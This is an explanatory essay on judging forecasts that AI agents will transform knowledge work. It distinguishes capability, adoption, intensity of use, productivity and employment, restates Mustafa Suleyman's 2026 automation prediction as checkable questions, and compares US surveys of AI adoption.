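# Judging predictions that AI agents will transform knowledge work in a given year

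## What is being predicted when a year is called the year of AI agents

Since 2025, each new year has brought predictions that AI agents will change office and professional work within about twelve months. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task with several steps, with little human direction between them. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that agents might "join the workforce" that year, as Newport recalls in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* A year later, Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026) carried a forecast from Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, that within a year assistants would be "constantly running in the background" and people would trust them to make decisions.

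Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, said on 7 December 2026 that AI models would outdo people on "many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks". He thought this likely in 2027 and certain by 2028, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*. Sandle (2026) writes in *AI becomes a co-worker and a cyber risk* that 2027 could be the year AI "becomes part of the workforce". Suleyman's prediction is about what models can do, while Sandle's is vague enough that readers could disagree at the end of 2027 about whether it had come true.

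Such a claim is useful because its date is near. Firms set budgets and hiring plans a year or two ahead, and many already plan around AI. IBTimes UK's *99% of CEOs Expect AI Layoffs by 2028* (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 99% of chief executives expected AI to reduce headcount within two years. By contrast, the research firm Gartner's (2026) list of predictions for "2027 and beyond" includes more than 10 billion autonomous agents clogging public services by the end of 2030, which is of little use in setting next year's budget. A near date also lets people check the result while they still remember who said what.

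The near date also makes the prediction risky to act on. A forecaster can be right about the direction and wrong by three years, and a firm that acted on the date suffers for it, perhaps with junior posts left empty and no agent able to do the work. Someone who sees one date missed and concludes that no change is coming makes the opposite mistake, which may do as much harm.

### Agents and knowledge work

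When a user asks a chatbot which morning train reaches Leeds before ten, it replies with a time. An agent asked to arrange the trip opens the rail company's site, compares fares, buys the ticket and adds the journey to the calendar. It returns to the user only if something goes wrong, such as the train being sold out.

This distinction is less clear in real products. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In one week of June 2026, Codex used an outside tool in 60.3% of exchanges, and ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, did so in 21.9%.

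Researchers have not settled on a definition either. *ASTELD* (2026) requires an agent to keep a memory between sessions, make multi-step plans, use outside tools, and act without needing approval for each step. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) uses a much looser definition, which covers any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. By that definition, a firm with a chatbot on its website already has an agent, and the year of AI agents has already passed. Autonomy also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes scales that run from a tool under full human control to a system that works with no oversight, and it places most of today's agents below the top. A system can therefore be an agent in the ordinary sense even if a human sets its task and checks the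 result.

Knowledge work is paid work done mainly with information, such as programming, law, accounting, analysis and administration. A payroll clerk who uses timesheets and contracts to work out what warehouse staff are owed does knowledge work, while the warehouse staff mostly do not. Programming is unusual among these kinds of work because code is text, comes in modules and gives quick feedback when it fails. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that the rest of knowledge work is "10 times messier". A prediction based on what agents have done for programmers therefore needs some further reason to hold for lawyers.

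### Five stages

A prediction about agents and work may refer to any of five stages:

1. Capability: what an AI system can do under test conditions.
2. Adoption: the share of firms or workers that use AI at all, by a stated definition.
3. Intensity of use: how much of the work people do with AI, for example the share of work hours in which they use it.
4. Productivity: output per hour worked, which economists call labour productivity.
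5. Employment or pay: how many people hold the jobs, and what they earn.

Suleyman's forecasts show how easily a speaker moves between these stages. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most of the tasks that people do "sitting down at a computer". This claim is about what happens in offices, so it concerns at least intensity of use. In June he said that AI would automate mundane tasks in that time but would not take over white-collar jobs (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*), so that forecast does not extend to employment. The December version concerns capability alone. Lichtenberg, referring to the dates, calls it "slightly roomier" than the February one, but the change of stage makes it far easier to fulfil, because models could beat people at most digital tasks in 2027 while most offices had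 automated very little.

Some predictions fall between stages. Gartner (2025) forecast that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by 2026, up from less than 5%. Unlike most predictions, this one has a number and a date, but it counts the applications that include agents, even if nobody uses those agents.

### One reconciliation, followed through

A hypothetical accountant at a wholesale company with 40 staff spends ten of their 160 working hours each month reconciling the company's cash ledger with its bank statement. The accountant matches every entry, explains every difference and corrects the mistakes.

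In a test on last year's files, an agent matches the entries and finds the same errors the accountant found, so the capability exists. But nothing changes at the wholesaler, because the manager in charge of its systems has not allowed outside software to read the bank account.

Then the company buys licences, and the accountant uses the agent to polish emails to suppliers. The company can now truthfully tell a survey that it uses AI, so it would count towards adoption, even though the reconciliation still takes ten hours by hand.

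In spring the manager relents and the agent starts doing the matching every month, so intensity of use jumps. But the accountant is responsible for the accounts and does not yet trust the agent, so she spends one hour preparing the files and nine rechecking every line. The work takes ten hours again, and output per hour has not changed.

After half a year without a bad match, the accountant checks only a sample and the entries the agent could not match. The job now takes four hours instead of ten, so output per hour on this task is 2.5 times what it was. The six hours saved are under 4% of the accountant's month and about 0.1% of the company's total working hours.

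The accountant uses the six hours saved to chase unpaid invoices, which the company had neglected for years, and headcount and salary stay the same. The company would cut a post only if it made similar savings across many tasks and its owner preferred a smaller payroll to getting more work done.

The last stage can also happen before the others. The owner might read a confident forecast in January and leave a junior post empty before any agent has worked on the ledger. Fortune (2026) reported Altman's complaint that "almost every company that does layoffs is blaming AI", whether or not AI was the reason, a practice called "AI washing". A layoff notice that mentions AI is therefore weak evidence that the earlier stages have happened.

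The same gaps show up in real data. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet Codex produced 16.5% of the text that individual users generated across Codex and ChatGPT, so the few who had adopted it used it heavily. They also found that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI text in June 2026 as in November 2025, though OpenAI's legal staff presumably did not complete 13 times as much legal work.

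### Where capability stands in late 2026

The wholesaler's agent is plausible. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People are also giving them larger tasks. In the first half of the year, the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request for a task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold, according to Johnston and colleagues. An automated classifier estimated the hours, and the figure counts requests whether or not the agent completed them. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

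The number of users grew fastest outside software development. By June people were using a coding agent to draft memos and analyse spreadsheets, so part of Newport's claim from around the turn of 2026, that nothing like the coding agents had appeared for other kinds of work, is out of date. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that agents could not yet manage the range of complex tasks and the long-term planning needed to automate many jobs fully, but that finding dates from February, before the current models. Readers who picture the chatbots of 2024 will greatly underestimate the first stage.

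The later stages are less advanced. The research firm Forrester found that three quarters of enterprise leaders said they were adopting agents, but only a small minority used them in daily operations, according to ITPro's *'Most enterprises are still unprepared to operationalize it'*. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, contrasted this with the warnings of the CEO, Dario Amodei. It is too early to call Amodei wrong, because he warned in 2025 that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within five years, a period that runs to 2030.

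### Who makes the predictions

The leaders of AI companies see models before anyone else does, so they know things about the models' capabilities that outsiders do not. They also sell agents and need investors, but these interests don't always lead them to exaggerate, because a company can benefit from an alarming forecast one year and a reassuring one the next. By the summer of 2026, Altman and Amodei had both softened their warnings about lost jobs. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026) attributed this to planned stock-market listings, public hostility to AI, and employment figures that showed no collapse. Amodei said his earlier warning had been meant to help policymakers prepare.

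Bold forecasts also come from companies that mainly buy AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘This revolution is happening in years, not decades’* that Dan Schulman, who runs the telecoms company Verizon, expects artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) within 18 months. Schulman has less to sell than Altman, and probably less direct knowledge of unreleased models.

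Consultancies and service firms sell advice, and a forecast of upheaval gives clients a reason to buy it. Rigby (2026), a director at a firm that works on digital transformation, expects in *AI Joins the Team* that agents will move in 2027 from helping people write to "doing whole jobs", such as preparing the weekly report. Cautious forecasts can also serve the forecaster's business. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecast that companies would put off a quarter of their planned AI spending until 2027, and advised them to consider hiring a provider to train their staff. Ryan Gavin, the marketing chief of the workplace chat service Slack, told Axios that 2026 would be "the year of the lonely agent", with hundreds of agents per employee and most of them idle. Gavin also said that the agents that matter will appear "where work happens", which roughly describes Slack's own product.

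Researchers tie their reputations to a thesis and may find it hard to give up. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that AI is a "normal technology" and that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. A sudden wave of unemployment would badly damage his credibility. Other researchers work for the companies they study. Johnston and colleagues are all employed or paid by OpenAI, and outsiders could not easily have obtained their data.

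Forecasting panels ask many people the same fixed questions and compare their answers with what happens. One example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of forecasts about AI run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Some panels include superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Scoring removes most of the reward for making dramatic predictions, but forecasters may still lean towards the consensus, because nobody is singled out for an error that everyone shares.

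Sceptics also have audiences, and they benefit from a year in which little happens. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, told Newport that the technology behind current agents would never deliver what its makers had promised. That claim has no end date, so no single year can confirm it, although later events could refute it. The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) makes a more testable claim, that people who predict the end of white-collar work underrate what other people's jobs involve.

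A speaker's interest in a forecast is a reason to ask for evidence and check their earlier ones, but it cannot show that the forecast is false. Microsoft, for example, would gain from Suleyman's prediction whether or not it came true.

### Base rates and probabilities

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in comparable past cases. If the wholesaler closed its books late in six of the last 24 months, the base rate for a late close is 25%. That is a sensible first guess for next month, before accounting for the bank's recent change of file format. For AI agents, the past cases might be earlier office technologies or earlier predictions of the same kind, and the base rate depends a good deal on which the forecaster picks.

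A probability forecast gives a claim a numerical chance of coming true, such as a 20% chance that a stated event happens by 31 December 2027. About one in five of the claims that a good forecaster puts at 20% will come true. Only a long run of outcomes can prove such forecasts wrong. Most year-ahead predictions about agents use words instead of numbers. Suleyman's "likely" for 2027 might mean 60% to one listener and 90% to another, while "certainly" for 2028 can only mean 100%.

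## Restating a prediction so that it can be checked

A probability is of little use until people agree on what it is a probability of. Forecasting tournaments settle this with resolution criteria, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true. Chief executives rarely supply one, so anyone who wants to judge their predictions has to write it for them, preferably before the result is in. The work takes five steps:

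1. Get the exact words, and the date on which the forecaster said them.
2. Mark the hedges, such as "may", "most" and "first".
3. Decide which of the five stages the forecaster meant: capability, adoption, intensity of use, productivity, or employment and pay.
4. Fix the population, the threshold, the deadline, the data source and the judge.
5. Ask the forecaster for a probability or, failing that, infer a range.

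In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman said that AI would fully automate most white-collar computer tasks within 12 to 18 months. His prediction is good for practice because it is bold and has a deadline, between February and August 2027.

### The words and the hedges

Suleyman spoke to Roula Khalaf, the editor of the *Financial Times*, in an interview that Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026) dates to 12 February. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, he expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He then turned to the work of people who sit at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, and said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated" within 12 to 18 months.

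A paraphrase is no substitute for the quotation. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, reported the interview for *Fortune* a day later. The headline referred to "all white-collar work" but the article referred to "most tasks", so anyone working from the headline would be grading a different claim.

Hedges make a forecast harder to prove wrong. If someone forecasts that AI "may" transform an office, no outcome can prove them wrong, and a forecast that the "first" agents will do a certain job comes true if one agent does it at one firm. Suleyman used neither word. He said "most", which means more than half, and "if not all" adds emphasis without raising that threshold. He also chose the word "fully", which makes his forecast easier to prove wrong.

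### Performance and automation

Suleyman's statement covers two different stages. Human-level performance is a capability, while automation concerns at least how intensively people use AI. He gave a timeframe of 12 to 18 months for automation but no separate date for human-level performance.

The rest of the interview points towards capability, though. In Stellar Moments' summary, Suleyman was describing "professional-grade AGI", a system that can do most of what an ordinary professional does in a day. He thought software engineering had already reached that point, since most engineers now use AI to produce nearly all of their code and spend their own time on reviewing, design and debugging. This is an odd example of full automation, because the engineers are still working. Perhaps he meant only that AI would produce the first version and a person would check it. But few people who read the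 quotation could have guessed that, and "fully" ordinarily means that nobody has to check the work. It is fairest to grade the two readings separately.

### Filling in the details

Suleyman named four occupations but no country. The questions below cover American workers in those occupations, because researchers already survey AI use at work in the United States. The questions count only work done at a computer, so they exclude a lawyer's time in court, for example.

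"Most" has to mean more than half, but the prediction also needs to specify how tasks are weighted. Suppose a lawyer sends forty emails and drafts one contract in an eight-hour day, and the contract takes six hours. If every task counts equally, an AI that handles only the emails has automated nearly all of the lawyer's work. Weighting tasks by hours is better, but the hours should be those a person would need without AI. Otherwise, a task that AI does in two minutes would count for almost nothing.

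"Human-level" needs a threshold too. In The Verge's *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job* (June 2026), the host asked Suleyman how he measured human-level performance in conversation. He answered that his AI assistant's daily briefing was better than his chief of staff could produce, but one user's opinion is a weak test. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced LEAP, gives a more usable standard. It counts a capability as achieved if an AI system does the task about as reliably as professionals do, and if the computing costs no more than a professional's pay for the same time.

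A forecaster who gives a range should be judged at its later end, which here is 12 August 2027. The judges could be three people with no stake in an AI company, and whoever writes the question should name them now. With those details fixed, Suleyman's statement becomes three questions, each about more than half of the computer work in the four occupations by the deadline.

| | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
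|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Capability | Intensity of use | Intensity of use |
| Question | Can an AI system do the work as reliably as a professional, at no greater cost? | Does AI produce the first complete version, whether or not a person then checks it? | Does AI do the whole task, with people checking only samples and exceptions? |
| Data source | A blind comparison by expert graders, from a body that does not sell AI | A survey of AI use by task, then work diaries if the survey leaves the answer open | The same survey and diaries |

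For the monthly reconciliation done by the accountant at the wholesale company, the three answers became yes at very different times. The lenient answer became yes when the agent passed its test on last year's files. The middle answer became yes in spring, when the agent did the matching and the accountant rechecked every line. The strict answer became yes only after half a year without a bad match.

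Getting the data is the hard part. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, measure the use of generative AI by occupation and task, which is the level of detail this claim needs. If a survey like this shows that workers use AI at all on less than half of their work, the answer to both the middle and strict questions is no. If they use it on more than half, the judges still do not know who produced the first version or who checked it. To find out, they would have to ask a random sample of workers to keep a diary of their tasks for a week. A sample of 400 diaries would give a figure accurate to within about five percentage points. That would cost money, but a firm deciding about its own staff could ask them the same questions in an afternoon.

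Hours of work would be a poor substitute, because people may report the same hours even when AI saves them time. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* point to "dark leisure", in which people stay at their desks but spend the saved time on something other than work.

The last step is to assign a probability. Suleyman gave none in February, so it would be best to ask him for one on each of the three questions. If he doesn't answer, his use of "will be" after "I think" suggests something like 70% to 95%. Other readers might choose a different range, so it is worth writing one down before August 2027. That range applies to whichever question he had in mind. A yes to the strict question guarantees a yes to the middle one, so a consistent forecaster can't give the strict one a higher probability. A forecaster could reasonably put the lenient question at 90% and the strict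 one at 10%.

### A question that needs little restating

LEAP's question about work is already close to checkable. Murphy and colleagues asked panellists what percentage of US work hours "will be estimated as assisted by generative AI" at certain dates. The figure would come from a future edition of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, or from a similar study chosen by experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute would appoint. Because of the words "will be estimated", panellists are predicting a published number, so a later dispute about the true share would not change whether they were right. The question also gave a baseline from a survey of 3,216 people, which put the share between 1.3% and 5.4%.

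Some of the panel's other questions have more detailed rules. The rules for a question about scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, cover what happens if the benchmark's problems change, if reports of scores stop because models have solved nearly everything, or if a model's training data included the problems. If credible reports are no longer available, at least three experts from outside the panel help decide the answer.

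Panellists answering the work-hours question saw a baseline of 2%, but a later version of the study gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert's forecast of 18% for 2030 was therefore a ninefold rise from the first baseline and a little over fourfold from the second. Anyone restating a prediction should note which version of the data supplies the baseline. The question also could not test Suleyman's claim, because "assisted" is a much lower bar than "automated" and covers an accountant who uses AI to polish an email.

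Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* reuses LEAP's wording for a prediction market, where people bet on the answer. It is a good sign when strangers can bet on a question as worded. But two of the market's answers, "5% - 10%" and "10% - 15%", both include 10%, so somebody may have to decide which one applies to a result of exactly 10%. LEAP dropped a question about the hours that schoolchildren spend with AI teaching tools because so many respondents had misread it. Trying a question out on two or three people first takes little effort and may reveal such problems.

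### A share mistaken for a probability

The results of another LEAP question were misreported. Murphy and colleagues gave panellists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as "best matching" what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The first version of the paper, dated 10 November 2025, reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute also wrote of a "23% chance" when it announced the results.

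But a forecast of how people will vote is different from a forecast of what they are voting about. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability *p*. The expert expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a share *b* to choose it even if progress is not. The share that the expert should expect overall is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Suppose an expert puts the probability of rapid progress at 5%, but expects 80% of the other panellists to recognise it if it happens (*a*) and 20% to report it even if it doesn't (*b*). The expected share of panellists reporting rapid progress is then 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 23%. A colleague who puts the probability at 40%, but thinks the panel is hard to impress, might set *a* at 50% and *b* at 5%, which gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05, also 23%. The two experts give the same answer even though one thinks rapid progress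 is eight times as likely as the other does. The expected share is sure to equal the probability only if every panellist would judge correctly.

Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, found the mistake within days. Her post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), originally criticized the scenarios. In the comments, she objected that the survey question included the words "best matching" but the paper's results left them out. She then asked whether the answers were probabilities at all. Another forum member worked through the arithmetic and raised the problem with the Institute, which corrected the paper and its forum announcement. Both now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

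The new sentence is accurate, but it doesn't correct the answers already given. The question and its scenarios ran to more than three pages, and at least one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted that he had answered with his own probability. Nobody knows how many others did the same. The Institute had a sensible reason to ask about votes, because it can count them in 2030, when people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. It could have asked for respondents' own probabilities as well. The mistake affected one of 18 questions, and the paper's other findings do not depend on it.

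Bouchard originally complained that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal, which left no option for anyone who expected less. That scenario had AI handling about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and by late 2026 agents often finish tasks of that size, so part of her complaint now looks weaker. But she was right that a list of options should cover every outcome.

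### How claims shift afterwards

Some claims are too vague to restate in a form that can be checked. In the June interview with The Verge, Suleyman said that superintelligence was "just around the corner". Asked how it differed from other names for very advanced AI, he replied that there was "a lot of fluidity around these phrases". A claim without a date or a settled meaning can never turn out false. In a critique published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), Michael Davis, a research fellow in its law faculty, argued that "AI hypesters" exploit this vagueness. Suleyman was more specific in the February interview, where he also predicted that, within the year, a model would be able to turn $100,000 into a million by inventing a product and building a business around it. To be checkable, that prediction needs only a limit on the number of attempts and on how much people may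 help.

A deadline can shift by accident when an article repeats a prediction without its original date. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft AI chief says white-collar work will be automated by 18 months* reprinted the *Fortune* story and kept the 18-month figure, but dated the interview only to "earlier this year". A reader who counted 18 months from late May would get November 2027. Davis, writing on 22 May, subtracted the time since the interview and got 9 to 15 months remaining.

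Suleyman loosened the deadline himself in June. When The Verge's host asked him twice whether he was keeping to his timeline, he neither confirmed nor withdrew it. Turning to the longer term, he said people could quibble over whether automating more and more work would take a few years, a decade or 20 years.

He was firmer about having said "tasks" and not "jobs", and he was right. But in February he had predicted that most professional tasks would be fully automated by a particular date. In June he said that "sub-tasks" would "increasingly" become automated, and his examples were sending an email, talking to a colleague and putting together a PowerPoint. An AI that drafts emails would satisfy the June version, and many already did.

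Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but the later statement needs its own dated entry, and the earlier one stays on the record. Sam Altman made his change of mind easy to record in May 2026, when he said that he had expected AI to have more impact on entry-level white-collar jobs by then, according to Tech.co's *AI Leaders Are No Longer Predicting A ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026).

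Critics and reporters tend to make a claim stronger than it was. Davis wrote that Suleyman gave people 12 to 18 months before AI had "completely absorbed" their jobs. Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers* reported that he had taken back a claim that AI would replace office workers, but he had not made that claim. Tech.co said Dario Amodei had predicted that AI could wipe out all white-collar jobs, but he had warned about half of the entry-level ones.

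If AI fully automated most of a lawyer's tasks, the lawyer's job would look very different, as The Verge's host pointed out, and the firm might need fewer lawyers. Whether it did would depend on how the firm used the time it saved, which Suleyman's February statement did not cover. Lawyers will almost certainly still have jobs in August 2027, but that alone will not prove him wrong.

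## Choosing a measure of adoption

Careful surveys conducted within about a month of each other at the end of 2025 put AI adoption in American workplaces at 18%, 41%, 54% and 78%. None of these figures is a mistake, so anyone judging whether "most" workplaces had adopted AI could have answered yes or no, depending on which survey they chose.

Allen (2026) compared these figures for the Federal Reserve in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The 18% is the share of firms that reported using AI in the previous two weeks in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the US Census Bureau conducts every two weeks. The 41% is the share of workers who answered yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" in the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. The 54% and 78% are the shares of the workforce at firms that use language models and at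 firms that use any kind of AI, respectively, based on the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of executives, the Survey of Business Uncertainty.

### Firms, workers and weights

Suppose a town has nine firms with ten employees each and one firm with 210. Only the large firm uses AI, and a third of its staff use it. Then 10% of the town's firms use AI, 23% of its workers use it, and 70% of its workers work for a firm that does.

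About 95% of firms in the United States have fewer than 50 employees, and together they employ only 27% of the workforce. Firms with 250 or more employees make up under 1% of firms and employ 56%. Large firms also use AI more, so the adoption rate is higher when firms are weighted by headcount than when each firm counts equally.

Allen thought that differences of this kind were probably the main reason the surveys' results varied, but the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) suggests that they explain less. It reports that 18% of firms in the Bureau's survey used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting therefore closes 14 points of the 60-point gap between the Census figure and the Atlanta Fed's 78%, leaving 46 points for other causes.

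Some of the remaining difference comes from the choice of technologies. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of seven that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, so a warehouse with a robot arm and no chatbot counts towards the 78%. The 54% for language models is more relevant to a claim about office work, but it is still well above 32%, although it covers fewer technologies.

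Part of the remaining gap may come from how people understand the question. The Census Bureau asked a stricter question for two years, and Allen suggests that businesses may still think it is asking about substantial use. The executives surveyed by the Atlanta Fed may know more about what their firms are doing, but may also feel pressure to report some use of AI. Between 10% and 11% of Census respondents said they did not know whether their firms used AI. Even if all of those firms did, the Census adoption rate would stay below 30%.

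The Census figures also suggest that firms' answers leave out some of their staff's AI use. The Bureau asked firms separately whether their workers used AI in their tasks, and 23% of firms, which employ 41% of workers, reported that they did. But in the workers' survey, 41% said that they used generative AI themselves. Both figures can be right only if everyone at those firms uses it. The surveys cover slightly different populations, and some workers may exaggerate, but it is more likely that the person filling in the firm's form does not know about all of their colleagues' AI use.

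Surveys of knowledge workers are the best starting point for judging predictions about them. Allen recommends the Census survey for questions about the share of businesses that use AI, and treats the Atlanta Fed's figure as an upper bound on how many workers have access to it.

Payment records give another estimate of adoption. By September 2026, more than half of businesses paid for an AI product, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The figure comes from Ramp, a provider of company cards and payment software whose customers are not a random sample of American firms. A payment also shows only that somebody bought a licence, and firms whose staff use only free tools do not appear in the records.

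### How a change of wording looked like growth

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services". This wording was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The Bureau then changed the phrase to "any of its business functions". The think tank EIG reports a rate of 10% in September under the old wording and 17.3% in November under the new one. Treating the two figures as one series would make adoption appear to have risen by nearly three quarters in two months.

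Hardly any of that was growth, since the old measure had risen by 3.9 points over the year to September, or about a third of a point a month. A manufacturer that used AI only to write its advertisements had correctly answered no to the old question and could now answer yes. In manufacturing, the new rate was 159% higher than the old one, by Allen's calculation. In professional services, where using AI to help write a report already counted as using it to produce the service, the new rate was 47% higher.

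The national rate then rose from 17.3% to 24.6% by the survey period ending 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of Census figures from the consultant Kent Applied. It took almost 11 months of firms taking up AI to raise the rate by those 7.3 points, about as much as the new wording had added by itself.

A forecaster who predicted in the summer of 2025 that the survey would show 15% by the end of the year would have been right for the wrong reason. Resolution criteria that rely on a survey should include the exact question and how the prediction will be judged if the wording changes.

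The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026. To comply with an executive order, it began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called AI and a new list of examples (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). This time the rate did not visibly jump. The next two readings were 24.2% and 25.0%, the second for the two weeks ending 1 November. But two readings are too few to detect a small effect, because the rate had moved by more than a point between surveys before, falling from 18.9% to 17.5% in early 2026.

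Small movements in this survey have misled people before. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart showing that AI use at firms with 250 or more employees had fallen from about 14% to about 12%. Willison updated the chart a year later. Under the broader question, the rate for those firms had risen from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The rate for firms with 20 to 49 employees, the group that would include the wholesaler, was 23.8%.

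### From any use to hours of use

In the survey of workers, the share using generative AI rose for a year and a half and then fell. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* puts it at 31.0% in November 2024, 40.7% a year later and 45.2% in May 2026. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* puts it at 40.5% in August 2026 and gives no reason for the drop.

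Each round of the survey has 5,000 to 6,000 respondents, so chance alone would rarely move the figure by 4.7 points. A summer lull doesn't explain the change well, because the figure rose in August 2025 and the figure from the Census survey of firms kept rising through the summer of 2026. The people who answered in August 2026 may have differed in some way that the weighting did not correct, or some workers may really have stopped using generative AI. The next round should help show which explanation is right. For now, the safest estimate is that 40% to 45% of American workers use generative AI for their jobs.

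But "use" can mean anything from a few times a year to every day, and most workers who use AI don't use it daily. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, 35% had used it in the past week and 12% had used it daily. The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) reports a similar level of daily use in a survey of 23,717 employees by the polling company Gallup in early 2026: 50% used AI at work at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week and 13% every day. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) describes another study involving Gallup in October, in which 28% used AI at least weekly.

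Some people who count as AI users hardly use it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) covers workers who use AI for at least one of 11 kinds of task. In the week before the survey, 24% of them used it every day, 46% used it on some days and 30% did not use it.

The share of work hours in which people use AI is a better guide to how much work has changed. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that this share rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The tracker's August figure is 5.3%, so the share fell along with adoption.

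In the second quarter, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI in the past week. If they worked the same hours as everyone else, they used AI for about 16% of their working time, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. More than two thirds regularly used AI, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

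The choice of measure would have mattered for the accountant at the wholesale company. If asked whether she used AI for her job, she would have said yes both when she only polished emails with it and when it matched the ledger every month. Only asking her about hours could have revealed the difference.

### Which firms and which occupations

The Census Bureau's 2026 study gives the most detail on what firms do with AI. From 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, it added questions to the BTOS covering 15 business functions, such as finance and customer service, and the tasks for which workers used AI. The sample has about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels of about 200,000, and each panel answers every 12 weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026).

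*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms that had adopted AI used it in three functions or fewer. Adopters used it most often in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Workers mainly used generative AI for writing, analysing documents and searching for information. Two thirds of users relied on AI only to assist with tasks, and 2% of firms reported that it had reduced employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used AI, about three times the national rate.

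A firm may also use AI without its workers doing so, for example in software that forecasts sales, and workers may use it without any decision by the firm. In late 2025, 13% of wholesale firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, while 48% of people working in wholesale said in the workers' survey that they used generative AI. Part of this gap arises because larger firms employ many of those people but each count as only one firm. The figures were 30% and 63% in finance, and 33% and 62% in professional services.

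Industries are a rough guide to occupations, because a bank employs cleaners as well as analysts. Bick and colleagues therefore asked about tasks directly. For each worker's occupation, they took the ten most important tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of what jobs involve. Workers marked the tasks they regularly did, then those they had used generative AI for.

Managers and people in business, finance and computing used it most. Use was lowest in personal services and in tasks involving manual work or face-to-face contact. Clerical and administrative workers used it less than researchers' ratings of their tasks would predict, perhaps because of data privacy rules or less experience with technology. Those workers are central to many predictions about office automation, so a forecaster who relied on the ratings alone would expect too much adoption too early.

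Bick and colleagues summarize adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. The share reaches half in only 40% of occupations and for fewer than 3% of tasks. Often, one person uses AI for a task that another with the same job title does by hand.

Figures for a single occupation can be unreliable because a national survey reaches few people in each. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming report that the share of hours assisted by AI among workers in the life, physical and social sciences went from 3.2% in the third quarter of 2025 to 6.1%, then 12.7%, then 10.1%. Scientists may well be using AI much more than before, but the jump to 12.7% is a poor basis for a forecast.

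### What company records add

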